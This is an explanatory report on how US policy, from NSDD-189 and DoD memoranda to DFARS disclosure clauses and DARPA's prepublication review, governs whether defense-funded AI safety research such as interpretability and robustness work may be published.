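# Publication freedom and the fundamental-research exemption in defense-funded AI safety work

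## How a safety result can come under government restriction

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems reliable, understandable and under human control. Universities, companies and nonprofits do most of it, and they publish much of what they find. In the United States, some of the money comes from defense and intelligence agencies, which want AI that does not fail unexpectedly. Under NSDD-189, a presidential directive from 1985, federal agencies leave unclassified fundamental research unrestricted unless a statute provides otherwise. Fundamental research means basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. A defense-funded safety project can qualify, fail to qualify, or qualify and still be subject to another rule, depending on what the project makes, what agreement the researchers signed and whose systems they studied.

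The two branches of safety research that matter most here are interpretability and adversarial robustness. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) defines interpretability as research that looks past a model's outputs to find out what the model has learned and what makes it act in a given way. Adversarial robustness is research on keeping AI systems reliable when someone deliberately tries to make them fail.

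### What a project produces, and what researchers expect to do with it

Interpretability and robustness projects rarely produce only a paper. An interpretability team that wants to know what a language model represents internally might train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into separate, more readable parts. The team then has a paper, the training code, the autoencoder's weights (a file of numbers) and probably a dataset of the texts that set off each part. A robustness team may have all of these and also a collection of attacks, such as the altered images, prompts or printed patterns that made a model fail. Readers of the paper learn that a kind of attack works, and the attack files may let them carry one out.

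Safety researchers generally expect to release most of this soon, often as a preprint before peer review. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) is a typical case. All its experiments use models with publicly downloadable weights and public text collections. The paper lists the hardware, software versions and settings for every experiment, and its supplementary material includes the code and computer-checkable proofs. Barez and colleagues also released code notebooks that reproduce key findings from the methods they survey, and they cite recent calls for interpretability claims to be reproducible and falsifiable.

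NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, does not require authors to release code, although doing so is customary. Its checklist, which appears in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), requires "some reasonable avenue for reproducibility", which can be detailed instructions, access to a hosted model or a released copy of the trained model. A team allowed to publish its paper but not its code could therefore still get the paper accepted. It would have a harder time if outsiders had no access to the system it tested, such as the vision system of a military vehicle, because they could not check the result by any of those means.

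Researchers also expect to choose their colleagues regardless of citizenship. The survey by Barez and colleagues has 27 authors, at institutions in Britain, Canada, Germany, Israel, Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. Foreign graduate students and postdocs do much of the daily work in American laboratories, so a limit on who may see a project's code can prevent a laboratory from taking the project.

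Funders outside the defense world have mostly shared these expectations, though even a civilian programme may not promise open publication in advance. In an early grant programme for alignment research (work on getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), OpenAI told recipients that it expected them to "publish or otherwise make publicly available" their results when the grant ended. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) leads a similar fund. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) sets no limit on applicants' nationality and lists papers, code and prototypes among acceptable results. But applicants asked twice whether they would need approval to publish, and both times the institute answered that it would depend on the case and the funder.

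### Who pays, and through which agreement

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds ambitious, high-risk projects for the Department of Defense (DoD), which official documents have called the Department of War since September 2025. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) does the same for the intelligence agencies. The Army, Navy and Air Force have their own research offices, such as the Office of Naval Research, which support a great deal of university science.

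Each of these agencies signs an agreement with a performer (the university, company or nonprofit that carries out the research), and the type of agreement determines which rules apply. *DARPA Contracting* (Nuckols, 2025), a talk by a member of the agency's contracts office, describes the types DARPA uses. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) and its defense supplement (DFARS) govern procurement contracts.

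| Agreement | Purpose | Rules | Typical performer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Support research for a public purpose | Government-wide grant rules and DoD's own | University |
| Cooperative agreement | As for a grant, with agency staff substantially involved in the work | As for a grant | University |
| Procurement contract | Buy goods or services for the government's direct benefit | FAR and DFARS | Established defense contractor |
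| Other transaction for a prototype | Obtain a prototype, which need not be hardware | Neither FAR nor DFARS | Company new to defense work |
| Other transaction for research | Support research for the public good, by default with the performer paying half where practicable | Neither FAR nor DFARS | Company new to defense work |

Grants and cooperative agreements differ in the agency's part in the work, according to the University of Southern Mississippi's *Federal Funding Mechanisms* (2021). An "other transaction" is an agreement that is not a contract, grant or cooperative agreement. Its attraction is flexibility, since the two sides can negotiate the clauses, as DARPA noted on its 2016 page *Contract Management*. A university can therefore ask for a clause protecting its right to publish, but it cannot assume the agreement will include one.

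Government money in this field may not come as a grant, though academic researchers tend to assume it will. According to Nuckols, grants and cooperative agreements do not suit many DARPA programmes, either because the work involves information the government protects or because DARPA wants a prototype. IARPA released five AI programmes in April (IARPA, 2026), and ExecutiveGov's *IARPA Unveils Five AI-Focused Research Programs to Advance Intelligence Capabilities* reports that the agency is using prototype other transaction agreements for them.

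Still, the type of agreement is only a clue to whether researchers may publish, and the solicitation is the better place to look first. DARPA says that each of its science and technology solicitations will state whether the work is fundamental research, and that its awards for such research will carry no publication restrictions, export controls or citizenship requirements.

Many researchers never sign anything with the agency. A company or university that holds the award directly, the prime awardee, may pass part of the work to another institution through a subaward. It also passes down some of the government's conditions, which lawyers call flow-down terms. Department of Defense grant rules let a grant recipient treat all the agreements it makes below the grant as "contracts", so the conditions in an agreement matter more than its label. DARPA's policy is to leave subcontracted unclassified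 research unrestricted if the prime contractor and the performer determine that it is fundamental and the contracting office certifies this. The subawardee therefore has to settle the question with the prime, which may be a defense contractor with less interest in publishing. Flow-down terms can delay agreements with universities. In a request for information about AI Forge, its new university programme on AI safety, DARPA asked universities which of these terms, including publication restrictions, keep them from signing a subaward within 30 days.

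### Budget activities 6.1, 6.2 and 6.3

DoD also sorts its research money by how close the work is to a usable system. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Research, Development, Test, and Evaluation (RDT&E)* lists eight categories, called budget activities, coded 6.1 to 6.8. The kind of safety research discussed here would mostly fall in the first three.

Budget activity 6.1 is basic research. *RDTE Budget Activities* gives the official definition as systematic study aimed at greater knowledge of phenomena "without specific applications towards processes or products in mind". Work on how neural networks in general come to store concepts would fit. Applied research, 6.2, starts from a recognised need and looks for ways to meet it. A project asking whether interpretability tools can warn an analyst that an image classifier is about to fail would probably be 6.2. Under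 6.3, advanced technology development, performers build components and integrate them into prototypes for field experiments or simulated tests. The result, according to the Department of Defense's *DoD Financial Management Regulation Volume 2B, Chapter 5* (2008), is "proof of technological feasibility". Fitting that warning tool to a drone and flying it would be 6.3 work.

The same people can take one line of research through all three codes in a few years. The codes describe what the money is for, while whether research is fundamental depends on whether scientists ordinarily share the results. The two overlap a good deal in practice, because the definition of fundamental research includes basic and applied research but not prototype development.

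### Four routes to restriction

A safety result can come under government control through classification, the terms of an award, designation as controlled unclassified information, or export controls. Each route has its own legal basis and responsible officials.

Classification is the strictest and the most familiar. It is a formal decision that information needs protection for the sake of national security, and people then need a clearance to see it. The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets four conditions, and all of them must hold:

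- An official with the authority to classify makes the decision.
- The government owns or controls the information, or someone produced it by or for the government.
- The information falls in one of eight categories, such as weapons systems or intelligence methods.
- The official determines that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

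Information is classified as Confidential if its release could reasonably be expected to cause damage, Secret if serious damage, and Top Secret if exceptionally grave damage.

The ownership condition protects most independent research, since a private laboratory's privately funded findings ordinarily do not belong to the government and were not produced for it. Findings made under an agency award are more exposed to classification. The categories are broad enough to include safety work. One covers scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and another covers "vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems" relating to it. A method for making a fielded drone's target-recognition software miss a vehicle is a clear example. Evaluations of AI models can also be classified. In June 2026 the White House ordered several departments to develop a classified process for benchmarking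 advanced cyber capabilities.

Under the order, officials may not classify basic scientific research information "not clearly related to the national security", and they should not classify anything if they have significant doubt about the need to. These limits offer little protection to research on a weapon's weaknesses, which is obviously related to national security, and the provision about doubt gives nobody a right to go to court. Officials can also classify a compilation of unclassified facts if the combination reveals something new that meets the standard for classification. A table of known failures across several military systems might qualify even if each failure had already been published.

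Research can also be classified after the work has started. A contractor or grantee who finds information that seems to require classification must protect it and promptly send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

Award terms restrict a result when the performer agrees, as a condition of funding, to let the sponsor see or approve what it publishes. One example is DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), a call for tools to attack the AI in military ground vehicles and drones so that testers can find its weaknesses. DARPA told applicants to expect to need its permission "before publishing any information or results relative to the program".

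Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is information that is not classified but that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect. In SABER, the guide that tells applicants which parts of the work are classified is CUI, and DARPA sends it only to eligible organisations, over a secure file exchange.

Export controls restrict the transfer of certain technology to foreign countries and foreign nationals. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover civilian and dual-use items, and the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover defense articles. A professor who shows controlled source code to a graduate student from India is legally exporting it to India, even if both are in Ohio, and may need a licence first.

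### Escaping one route and meeting another

These rules depend on different facts, so satisfying one does not satisfy the others. Suppose a team finds a printed pattern that makes a commercial object detector miss cars. To classify the result, an official would have to describe how releasing it could damage national security, which would be difficult because the detector is sold publicly and no military system is involved. But if the team works under terms like SABER's, it still needs DARPA's permission to publish.

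If the team's grant has no such term, the team can post the paper. But if it tuned the pattern on drone footage that DoD supplied as CUI, it can't release the footage, and it may also have to withhold any figure that reproduces a frame of it. Readers then can't fully check the paper's claim.

If the project were privately funded, it would have no government sponsor, and if it also used public images, it would involve no controlled unclassified information (CUI). Export controls would still apply, regardless of who funded the work. If the project relied on controlled software, sending that software to a coauthor abroad would still be an export.

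A single programme can also combine several restrictions. DARPA expected SABER's performers to work at the unclassified, CUI and Secret levels, and it barred non-US organisations and individuals from taking part. Even if a result from that programme were unclassified, contained no CUI and appeared on no export-control list, the researchers would still have to ask DARPA before publishing it.

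## NSDD-189 and the policy of leaving unclassified research open

DARPA's promise to leave fundamental research unrestricted rests on a policy from the late Cold War. In the early 1980s, American officials believed that the Soviet Union was improving its weapons with American science and technology. In a January 1982 statement that the National Academies quoted later that year, Frank Carlucci, the deputy secretary of defense, argued that the Soviets were exploiting scientific exchanges to gather technical information for their military. DoD was considering a rule to let it read manuscripts on sensitive subjects before publication if it had paid for the research. The National Security Agency already reviewed papers on cryptography under a voluntary agreement with researchers.

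### The Corson report

DoD and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American university science, sponsored a National Academies study of the problem. The study's report, *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), is usually called the Corson report after the panel's chairman, Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. The panel accepted that a good deal of American technology had reached the Soviet Union and that some Soviet exchange visitors had intelligence assignments. But it concluded that very little of the loss came from universities or open scientific communication. It was especially concerned about practical know-how, which a visitor gains by working on a project for a long time. It also warned that controls could weaken the country's defenses by slowing the research that American forces and companies depend on.

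The panel recommended leaving all university research unrestricted, whether basic or applied, unless the technology met four conditions:

- It is advancing fast, and little time passes between basic science and application.
- It has direct military uses, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
- The Soviet Union would soon gain a significant military benefit from it.
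- The United States is the only source, or the other sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

The panel described a small "gray area" of research that might meet all four conditions without warranting classification. The government could bar citizens of designated countries from such projects. It could also ask authors to send it certain manuscripts when they submitted them to a publisher, and would then have 60 days to seek changes but no power to order them. The panel advised against using export controls in these cases and wanted the government to keep count of the restrictions it imposed.

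Most AI safety research today would fail the fourth condition, because researchers in many countries publish on the same questions. Findings about the AI in a particular American weapon might meet it.

### The text of the directive

President Reagan's directive is dated 21 September 1985, and the White House announced it six days later. The announcement (Reagan Library, 1985) presented the policy as a response to fears that efforts to keep sensitive technology from adversaries would also restrain open science. The directive, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (White House, 1985), is about a page long. It cites the Corson report's finding on universities but does not adopt the report's gray area, an intermediate tier of manuscript review between open and classified research.

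NSDD-189 defines fundamental research as research whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community". It distinguishes this from proprietary research and from industrial development, design, production and use of products, whose results companies and governments ordinarily restrict. The word "ordinarily" makes the definition depend on custom. A study of how image classifiers fail is fundamental research because the people who do such studies normally publish them, even if the Army funds the work and hopes to use the results. Testing the vision system of a military vehicle is a harder case because the methods may be the same, but people who test weapons ordinarily keep their results to themselves.

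The policy covers federally funded research at colleges, universities and laboratories. Branscomb (1985), in *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, pointed out that this in principle includes open research in company laboratories. An AI safety nonprofit would presumably count as a laboratory too, although the directive does not define the word.

NSDD-189's central commitment is that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". The directive does not define "products". Its stated subject is scientific, technical and engineering information, a category that easily includes papers and datasets and probably includes training code and model weights. A collection of working attacks is less certain to qualify because it is both a research result and a tool.

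When national security requires control, the directive requires agencies to use classification. An agency must decide whether classification is appropriate before it makes an award, and it must review its awards periodically. An early decision lets universities that do not accept classified work turn the project down before they hire anyone. Branscomb, then chief scientist at IBM, expected many campuses to turn down such projects.

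The last sentence forbids any other restriction on the "conduct or reporting" of unclassified fundamental research. "Reporting" means publication, and "conduct" is broad enough to include rules about who may work on a project. But the sentence ends with "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". Branscomb described this exception as a second, "more subtle" way out for agencies and named the laws behind the export controls as examples. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, called the phrase a loophole. It said the memorandum sent to cabinet officers with the directive stressed the agencies' power to control unclassified information under such statutes and did not mention any need to preserve openness.

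Read strictly, the exception is still fairly narrow. It requires a law passed by Congress, so an agency's own preference for secrecy would not be enough.

### Legal force

A presidential directive is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It stays in force until a president revokes it, and revoking it does not require Congress. NSDD-189 governs how federal agencies treat the research they fund. It gives researchers no right to publish and no remedy if an agency ignores it. A researcher whose sponsor blocked a paper probably could not enforce the directive in court, especially after signing an agreement that let the sponsor block publication.

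JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the government, takes a stronger view in *Fundamental Research Security* (2019), which calls the directive's principles "the law of the land" because the FAR incorporates them. That gives the principles a stronger legal basis in procurement contracts, but not in the grants and other agreements that the FAR does not govern.

In practice, the directive has been most useful in negotiation. By 2004, universities had been citing NSDD-189 for years when they negotiated award terms with the government, according to *Restrictions on Research Awards*, published that year by a task force of two associations that represent research universities, the Association of American Universities (AAU) and the Council on Governmental Relations (COGR). The argument carries some weight because the government's negotiators are supposed to follow the same policy.

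### The Rice letter and the surveys of restrictive clauses

The first reaffirmation came in November 2001, in a letter from Condoleezza Rice, then the national security adviser. Rice (2001) was replying to Harold Brown, a former secretary of defense, who had passed on a policy council's concerns about export controls and fundamental research. The letter came seven weeks after the September 11 attacks but does not mention them. Rice promised a review of the export controls that affect basic research and wrote that "in the interim" NSDD-189 "shall remain in effect". This was a temporary answer while the review went on, though universities have since cited the letter as a plain reaffirmation.

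Meanwhile, universities were seeing more restrictions. According to The Scientist's *Contract conflicts*, Duke University had been receiving about one government contract a year that required prepublication review of fundamental research, but it received four in the months after the September 11 attacks. The attacks can't fully explain the increase, because AAU and COGR had begun to hear similar complaints in the spring of 2001.

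To collect data, the two associations formed a task force of 20 public and private universities, including Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford. From August 2003 to February 2004, each university used a web form to report clauses that restricted publication or the participation of foreign nationals, and recorded how the negotiations ended. The task force left out classified contracts and cases where a company was spending its own money, because NSDD-189 does not apply to them. The same 20 universities repeated the exercise for the second half of 2007, and COGR and AAU's *Restrictions on Research Awards* (2008) reports the results.

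| Restrictions reported by the 20 universities | 2003–04 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on publication | 105 | 91 |
| (of which DoD's disclosure clause) | (47) | (44) |
| Limits on foreign nationals | 29 | 26 |
| Clauses mentioning export controls | Not listed separately | 26 |
| Other limits on access or dissemination | 4 | 37 |
| **Total** | **138** | **180** |
| Awards rejected because of such terms | 15 | 16 |

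The disclosure clause in DoD's supplement to the FAR bars a contractor from releasing any unclassified information about the contract without a contracting officer's written approval, unless the information is already public. In the first survey, the universities accepted the clause as written 18 times, negotiated different language 19 times and turned down three awards, with seven cases still pending. Two universities accounted for 16 of the 18 acceptances, so a researcher's freedom to publish depended a good deal on which university was negotiating.

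In the first survey, 77 of the 138 restrictions came with defense money that had passed through a company, and only 19 came directly from DoD. New demands could also arrive after an agreement was signed. In the second survey, one university had worked for a year under acceptable terms on a DARPA-funded subcontract when the company above it told it that DARPA wanted every publication to carry a notice that it might contain export-controlled information. That university and another subcontractor protested that their research was fundamental and that neither subcontract contained such a requirement.

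These surveys are good evidence that officials and contractors regularly proposed terms that conflicted with the directive. They do not show how common the terms were, because the universities reported only the awards that had them. The rise from 138 to 180 is also hard to interpret. The number of limits on publication fell slightly, and the whole increase came from clauses about export controls and other kinds of access. COGR and AAU acknowledged that better reporting might explain part of the rise, although their members also thought that companies and contracting officers were writing stricter terms.

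### The DoD memoranda of 2008 and 2010

In autumn 2007, a National Academies committee urged agencies to follow NSDD-189 in their grants and contracts. DoD responded in June 2008 with a memorandum from John Young, the under secretary responsible for acquisition. DoD had set up a team to review its restrictions on academic research, and COGR and AAU describe the memorandum as a direct result. The Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Renounces Security Restrictions on Unclassified Research* (2008) also links it to complaints about restrictions since the 2001 attacks.

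Under the Department of Defense's 2008 memorandum *Contracted Fundamental Research*, DoD will not restrict the results of contracted fundamental research except when they are classified or "as otherwise required by statute, regulation, or Executive Order". This exception is wider than the one in NSDD-189, which mentions only statutes. The executive branch, not Congress, writes regulations and executive orders. DoD's disclosure clause is part of a regulation, and the present CUI system rests on an executive order. A contracting officer could therefore argue that the memorandum permits a restriction that NSDD-189, read strictly, forbids.

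The memorandum also uses budget codes to identify contracted fundamental research, which includes all work funded as basic research (6.1), wherever the performer is, and applied research (6.2) done on a university campus. DoD makes an exception for "rare and exceptional" 6.2 projects that are highly likely to disclose how military systems perform, or to disclose manufacturing technologies unique and critical to defense. In those cases, the award must also record the agreed restrictions.

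Safety researchers can apply this rule more easily than the directive's definition. If a university laboratory uses 6.2 money to study whether interpretability tools can predict a classifier's failures, its work is presumed open. A nonprofit doing the same study does not get that presumption, though its work may still be fundamental research under NSDD-189. A campus project that measures how often a fielded drone misidentifies vehicles could fall under the exception, because an error rate describes how a military system performs.

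Ashton Carter, Young's successor, issued a second memorandum in May 2010. Aftergood (2010), in *DoD Affirms Policy on Open Research*, found it nearly identical to the first and wrote that it was "not evident" what had prompted it. The memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Fundamental Research* (2010), mentions only "residual issues" and a wish for consistency across the department. It does add a rule on subcontracts, the main source of restrictions in the surveys. Restrictions on the prime contract must not flow down to subcontracts certified as fundamental research unless a statute, regulation or executive order requires it, and DARPA now follows this rule. Carter also let officials leave research at 6.3 and above unrestricted where they found that useful, so prototype funding does not automatically rule out publication.

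Both memoranda require senior officials to review exceptions for research on campus, which makes a restriction harder to impose. The surveys cannot show whether practice improved, because the second survey ended six months before the first memorandum. The memoranda apply only to DoD. IARPA belongs to the intelligence community, so it is subject to NSDD-189 but not to DoD's working rule or approval requirements.

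### JASON on controlling whole fields

By 2019 the main worry was China. NSF asked JASON whether some areas of fundamental research needed tighter control. JASON reviewed classified and public evidence and found problems, such as researchers who did not disclose their foreign commitments. But it concluded that controlling areas of research beyond what NSDD-189 allows was "neither feasible nor desirable".

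JASON gave AI as its first example of a field that could not be restricted as a whole. AI is used across biology, chemistry, physics, engineering and social science, so officials would have no clear way to decide which projects the restrictions covered. Even if they could, JASON argued, the restrictions would shrink the pool of people able to advance the field. It urged NSF to support reaffirming NSDD-189 and to discourage new CUI categories for research. In its view, such categories would work only if broad fields were "born controlled", meaning restricted until a reviewer released them. It preferred using classification to place strict controls on narrow areas.

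This is a convincing case against restricting AI research as a whole, but a weaker one against restricting individual findings. An agency that withholds a set of attacks on one targeting system can easily define what it is restricting. JASON's advice would still matter in that case, because the agency would have to meet the conditions for classification instead of relying on a clause in the award.

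### The unstable line between basic and applied research

Another criticism concerns the categories themselves. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) studied how DoD describes the AI research it wants from academics. They downloaded 46,175 solicitations from the government's grants website, kept those from DoD and ended with 7,187 documents from 2007 to 2023. To choose documents for close reading, they used a search engine, a program that grouped reissues of the same call, and a topic model, which sorts text by theme. They interpret selected calls and do not estimate how many fit the pattern they describe.

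A 2024 fellowship call is for "blue sky" basic research that also relates to long-term national security needs. Another call for basic research concerns the "Internet of Battlefield Things", and a Navy call offers basic and applied funding for AI with little distinction between them. Widder and colleagues conclude that the label "basic" lets academics think of their work as separate from war while the funding steers it towards military uses.

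They are concerned with the moral responsibility of researchers and do not argue for secrecy. But their evidence could support an argument for it, because if basic research is already directed at the battlefield, a policy that keeps it open because it is basic looks hard to defend.

NSDD-189 covers both basic and applied research, and its test is whether the results are ordinarily published, regardless of how the sponsor hopes to use them. Universities can apply the same test. Carnegie Mellon receives 42 percent of its research funding from DoD, according to Widder and colleagues, and by default requires this work to be free of publication restrictions. It sends most restricted projects to separate units.

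I think this reply succeeds for the directive but only partly for DoD's practice.

The 2008 and 2010 memoranda restore the distinction between basic and applied research for off-campus work, which is presumed open if funded under budget code 6.1 (basic research) but not under 6.2 (applied research). Defining fundamental research by whether its results are ordinarily published also has a weakness, because a project may lose that status if the performer agrees to let the sponsor withhold results. The export rules, which borrow the directive's definition, make this consequence explicit.

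### The directive in late 2026

NSDD-189 appears to remain in force. The chapter on protecting research from foreign theft and exploitation in the White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026), published in August, does not name, amend or replace the directive. The chapter builds on National Security Presidential Memorandum 33, a research-security policy from President Trump's first term that focuses on foreign interference and on what researchers must disclose about their outside ties.

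The chapter endorses an open research environment. Its new measures include automated vetting of proposals, continuous monitoring of some funded projects and a ban on fundamental research funding for high-risk entities, such as listed Chinese military companies. These measures concern who receives money and who takes part, and none requires approval to publish. The chapter does not mention NSDD-189, but this has no legal effect, since a strategy does not revoke a directive by omitting it. Still, an official who relied on the chapter would learn a good deal about screening researchers but would not be reminded that classification is the proper way to control their results.

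The strategy also encourages agencies to use other transactions for eligible research and prototype projects, which may matter more for publication. NSDD-189's ban on restrictions covers all federally funded fundamental research, so it should apply to these agreements. The FAR provision does not apply to them, and DoD's working rule refers only to grants and contracts. A safety team negotiating publication terms for an other transaction would therefore have less to cite.

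## How award terms and prepublication review work

A defense-funded team's freedom to publish usually depends on decisions officials make long before anyone writes a paper. A programme manager decides what kind of research to ask for, and applicants describe what they would do. A contracting officer, who can sign contracts for the government, then decides which terms go into the award.

### From the solicitation to the award

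The Department of Defense's 2008 memorandum requires programme managers to decide, before they issue a solicitation, whether they expect the work to be only fundamental research. The current general call from the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, which funds basic research for the Air Force and Space Force, states, "We expect to fund only fundamental research." The office expects to award about $200 million, mostly in three-year projects that each receive $100,000 to $300,000 a year, which would suit a small interpretability group. But it may use contracts and other transactions as well as grants, so a successful applicant still has to read the award terms.

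DARPA's programmes more often mix university research with prototype building. Under its standard solicitation language, proposers can argue for fundamental status by stating which parts of the work they consider fundamental and why. They can claim the status for a subawardee even if the prime awardee's own work does not qualify. DARPA makes the final decision.

A good argument would follow NSDD-189's definition. The team could explain that it will study publicly available models with public data and that researchers ordinarily publish such results at machine-learning conferences. Saying that the team will not test any military system also helps, because DoD's exception for campus research is partly about how those systems perform.

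In a DoD procurement contract, the contracting officer must determine in writing that the work is fundamental research. The guidance attached to the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), issued in July, lets the officer apply the determination to the whole contract or to a specified part of the work. The officer must make it when the project enters the statement of work, either before the award or in a later modification. A team that finishes a paper without a determination can't easily get one afterward. It would have to ask for approval of the paper or persuade the parties to modify the contract.

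A project's status as fundamental research can also change during the work. The 2008 memorandum requires programme managers to monitor fundamental research and act if its character changes. A project that begins with public image classifiers and moves on to a drone's own software would be an obvious candidate for reassessment.

The Department of Defense's *Presentation of DoD-Related Scientific and Technical Papers at Meetings* (2016), also known as DoD Instruction 5230.27, requires any DoD restriction on publishing fundamental research to appear explicitly in the award and to match the solicitation. If a university answers a call for fundamental research and then receives a draft award with an approval clause, it can object that the clause does not match the solicitation. It should object before signing, because signing means accepting the clause.

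### The DFARS disclosure clause

In surveys in 2003–04 and 2007, universities complained about DFARS 252.204-7000, "Disclosure of Information", more than any other clause. It bars contractors from releasing information about the contract or any related programme to anyone outside their own organisation without approval. The ban applies to every medium, so it covers code and model weights as well as papers. It also covers sending a draft to a coauthor at another university or to a conference's anonymous reviewers.

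The clause has three exceptions:

- The contracting officer has approved the release in writing beforehand.
- The information was already in the public domain.
- The information comes from a project that involves no covered defense information and that the contracting officer has determined in writing to be fundamental research.

Covered defense information is, roughly, controlled unclassified information (CUI) that DoD supplies for a contract or that the contractor collects or produces in carrying it out.

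The exception for fundamental research applies only if the contracting agency, the contractor and the research performer scoped and negotiated the project together, so a university and a company can't create it between themselves. Even a researcher's well-founded belief that the work is fundamental is not enough. The condition about covered defense information applies to the whole project, not each paper, so a team that runs one experiment out of twenty on marked drone footage could lose the exception for the other nineteen. The team can avoid this by putting the sensitive experiment in a separate part of the contract, since the determination may cover only part of the work.

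A contractor who needs approval must apply at least 10 business days before the planned release and identify the information, the medium and the purpose. The clause sets no time limit for the contracting officer's answer and no standard for refusing, and it does not treat silence as approval.

The exception for fundamental research did not exist when the universities took part in those surveys. The Department of Defense (2013) added it two years after proposing the change, to carry out its own policy on fundamental research. The October 2016 version added the condition about covered defense information. An award-review form from Louisiana Tech (2019) still used the earlier wording, which lacked that condition. A reviewer who relied on the form could have treated a project as exempt without checking what data it used.

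The 2025–2026 overhaul of federal procurement rules moved the instructions for using the clause but did not change the clause's substance. *DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations* (2026) explains that DoD is first issuing class deviations, which contracting officers follow in place of the codified rules, and will then hold a formal rulemaking with public comment. The July deviation keeps the clause's number and October 2016 date, but the instruction on when to use it is now at section 240.372-3(a). The codified version, DFARS's *Disclosure of Information* (2016), still points to 204.404-70(a). The rulemaking could change the numbering again.

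Contracting officers are to insert the clause when the contractor will handle or generate unclassified information that "may be sensitive and inappropriate for release to the public". Before discussing exceptions, a university whose project uses only public models and public data can cite this instruction and ask the officer to leave the clause out.

The clause also appears in agreements that are not ordinary procurement contracts. Textron Systems' *Tailored FAR and DFARS Clauses Incorporated Into Agreement* adapts it by giving approval authority to an "Agreement Officer", a title that suggests an other transaction. DFARS does not govern other transactions, but the parties can include its language in one. The adapted version keeps the exception for fundamental research, and a university negotiating such an agreement should check that its own version does too.

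### DARPA's own clause

DARPA includes its own restriction clause, or one with similar wording, in awards for research that is not fundamental. The clause allows the performer and its subawardees to share information with each other, but they may not publish or disseminate anything developed under the award, or contained in its reports, "without prior written approval of DARPA's Public Release Center". DARPA also reviews technical reports before the performer first distributes them, to decide which distribution statement (a marking of who may receive the document) they should carry.

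| | DFARS 252.204-7000 | DARPA's clause |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | DoD procurement contracts likely to involve sensitive unclassified information | DARPA awards for research that is not fundamental |
| What it covers | All unclassified information about the contract or a related programme | Information developed under the award or contained in its reports |
| Who approves release | Contracting officer | Public Release Center |
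| When to apply | At least 10 business days ahead | At least three weeks ahead |
| What needs no approval | Public-domain information and results of projects determined to be fundamental research | Exchanges between the performer and its subawardees |

DARPA makes exceptions to its policy of openness on two grounds. The first is that "control is necessary for national security reasons". The second is the rare exception in DoD's memoranda, for example for work highly likely to disclose how a military system performs. The memoranda limit this exception to applied research on campus, but DARPA does not.

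The first ground is harder to reconcile with NSDD-189, under which classification is the proper control when national security requires one. If DARPA means that it will classify such research, its policy is consistent with the directive. But as written, the policy could also support an approval clause on unclassified research. A university facing that clause should ask which ground DARPA is relying on and, if it is national security, why classification is not the right control.

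### What happens in a review

To request release, a performer emails DARPA the material with a form giving its title and authors, a plain-language description of about 30 words, and its length and type. The request also includes the conference or other event, the date by which the performer wants an answer, the programme manager, and the award number. DARPA asks for at least three weeks' notice and a justification if the performer wants a faster answer.

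DARPA also warns that unusual file formats may take longer to review. This matters for safety research, which can produce files such as a sparse autoencoder's weights or a folder of attack images. A team that wants to release such files should ask DARPA early how to submit them.

Under DoD Instruction 5230.27, reviewers look for classified information, technical data that DoD may withhold from the public, and anything else that a statute, regulation or DoD policy restricts. They can clear the paper, recommend specific changes that would allow its release, or refuse clearance. If they refuse, they must explain how to appeal. The instruction calls for reviews to be as quick as possible and for an explanation when one is late, but a late review does not count as approval.

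When a paper needs review, the authors must submit it before they send it to a conference. They may submit only the abstract at first, but clearing the abstract does not clear the paper. The instruction also requires any necessary review before DoD scientific information goes online, so authors can't post a preprint while they wait.

These rules fit badly with machine-learning research, where authors often revise a paper until the day of the deadline. Many conferences then give authors about a week to answer reviewers, and authors commonly use that time to run new experiments. With a three-week lead time, a team under an approval clause would often have to leave those results out. The team could reduce the problem by clearing in advance a longer version that includes every experiment a reviewer might plausibly request.

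DARPA treats publicity differently from research results. Press releases and marketing materials always need its review, even when they concern fundamental research, so a university could publish a paper without permission and still need DARPA's approval for the news story about it. Blog posts are harder to classify. Safety researchers often use them to explain a paper, and sometimes a post is the only published account of a result. A technical post looks like a research result, while a post celebrating the grant looks like publicity, and DARPA's definition of "information" includes website content. The team should settle with DARPA how blog posts will be treated before it needs to publish one.

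### Whether DARPA reviews fundamental-research papers

DARPA's public-release page seems to contradict itself. Under one passage, unclassified fundamental research does not require prepublication review, whether a prime awardee or a subawardee does it, and the resulting papers "are exempt from DARPA's public release controls". Another passage, under a heading that covers both fundamental and non-fundamental research, requires performers to submit a request "for all material intended for open publication". Read literally, the second passage would require review of the exempt papers too.

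The exemption probably prevails. The second passage sets out a procedure, and its heading may mention fundamental research only because press releases about such work need review. The exemption is also more specific and rests on DoD Instruction 5230.27, which requires contractors to submit presentations only if their contract specifically says so.

But the instruction's exemption gives way to statutes, regulations and executive orders. The instruction's 1987 predecessor, which the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) reproduces, allowed no control except classification "unless required by law". The newer wording makes it easier for an official to argue that a regulation such as DFARS overrides the exemption.

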